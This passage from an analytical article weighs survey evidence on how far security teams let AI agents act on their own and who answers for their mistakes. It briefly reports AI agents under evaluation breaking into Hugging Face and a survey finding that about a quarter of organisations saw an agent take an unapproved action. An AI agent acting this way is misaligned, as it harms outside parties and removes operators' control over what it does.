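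Blame is harder to trace. Nandakumara says that the manager who approved an agent's use should answer for its mistakes, and that security teams become responsible by default when nobody names an owner. He adds that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. That could make the named person more cautious, or it could encourage engineers to allow automatic action because somebody else has accepted the risk.

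People's answers in the surveys do vary with their jobs. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Exabeam, which sells security software, had Sapio Research survey 1,000 professionals. According to Exabeam's *How AI Is Transforming Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025), 29% of teams trusted AI on its own, but only 10% of analysts did.

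Analysts may be more cautious because they see more of the mistakes or have to deal with them. But Darktrace's respondents were describing what AI could do, not what they wanted, which suggests that executives may instead overestimate how advanced their organisations are. Bromiley found a similar gap on a different subject. Asked the same question, 50% of security leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. If executives do overestimate, Darktrace's overall figure of 14% is more likely to be too high than too low, since most of its respondents held leadership roles.

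### After an agent does harm

The last prediction was that one well-known harmful action would lead operators elsewhere to withdraw their agents' authority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the agents' behaviour.

Candon told ITPro that recent high-profile incidents with agents had left security leaders wary, and that the word "autonomous" made many of them scared, sceptical or distrustful. He speaks to many potential customers, so he may well be right about the mood. But he also has a commercial interest in this view, because the agent he sells cannot change anything and so is easier to sell to a nervous buyer. He did not claim that anyone had taken authority away from an agent they already used.

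The Hugging Face attack also differs from the accident in the prediction. Agents carrying out a test of attacking skills harmed an outside company, whereas the prediction concerned a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down part of its own customer's business. A security manager could reasonably be alarmed by the attack and still see no reason to stop a product from isolating laptops, particularly if the product can do little else.

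The adoption figures cannot show an effect either, because the surveys questioned different people in different ways and counted who used agents, not who had reduced an agent's authority. The gap between DeMattia and Gruber's 31% from February and Flashpoint's 25% from October therefore does not show that defenders retreated, nor does Strike48's rise from 36% in May to 74% show that they rushed ahead.

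Bad experiences don't seem to have stopped organisations from delegating to AI. In the survey that Help Net Security describes, three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter had seen an agent take an action nobody had approved. Since 70% now let AI do things that needed approval a year earlier, at least 45% must have both had a problem or warning sign and given AI more authority.

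This is some evidence against a general retreat, but the survey doesn't show the order of events. Some organisations may have given AI more authority, had a problem because of it, and then withdrawn only part of that authority, leaving AI with more than it had a year earlier. The fifth prediction is also untested.
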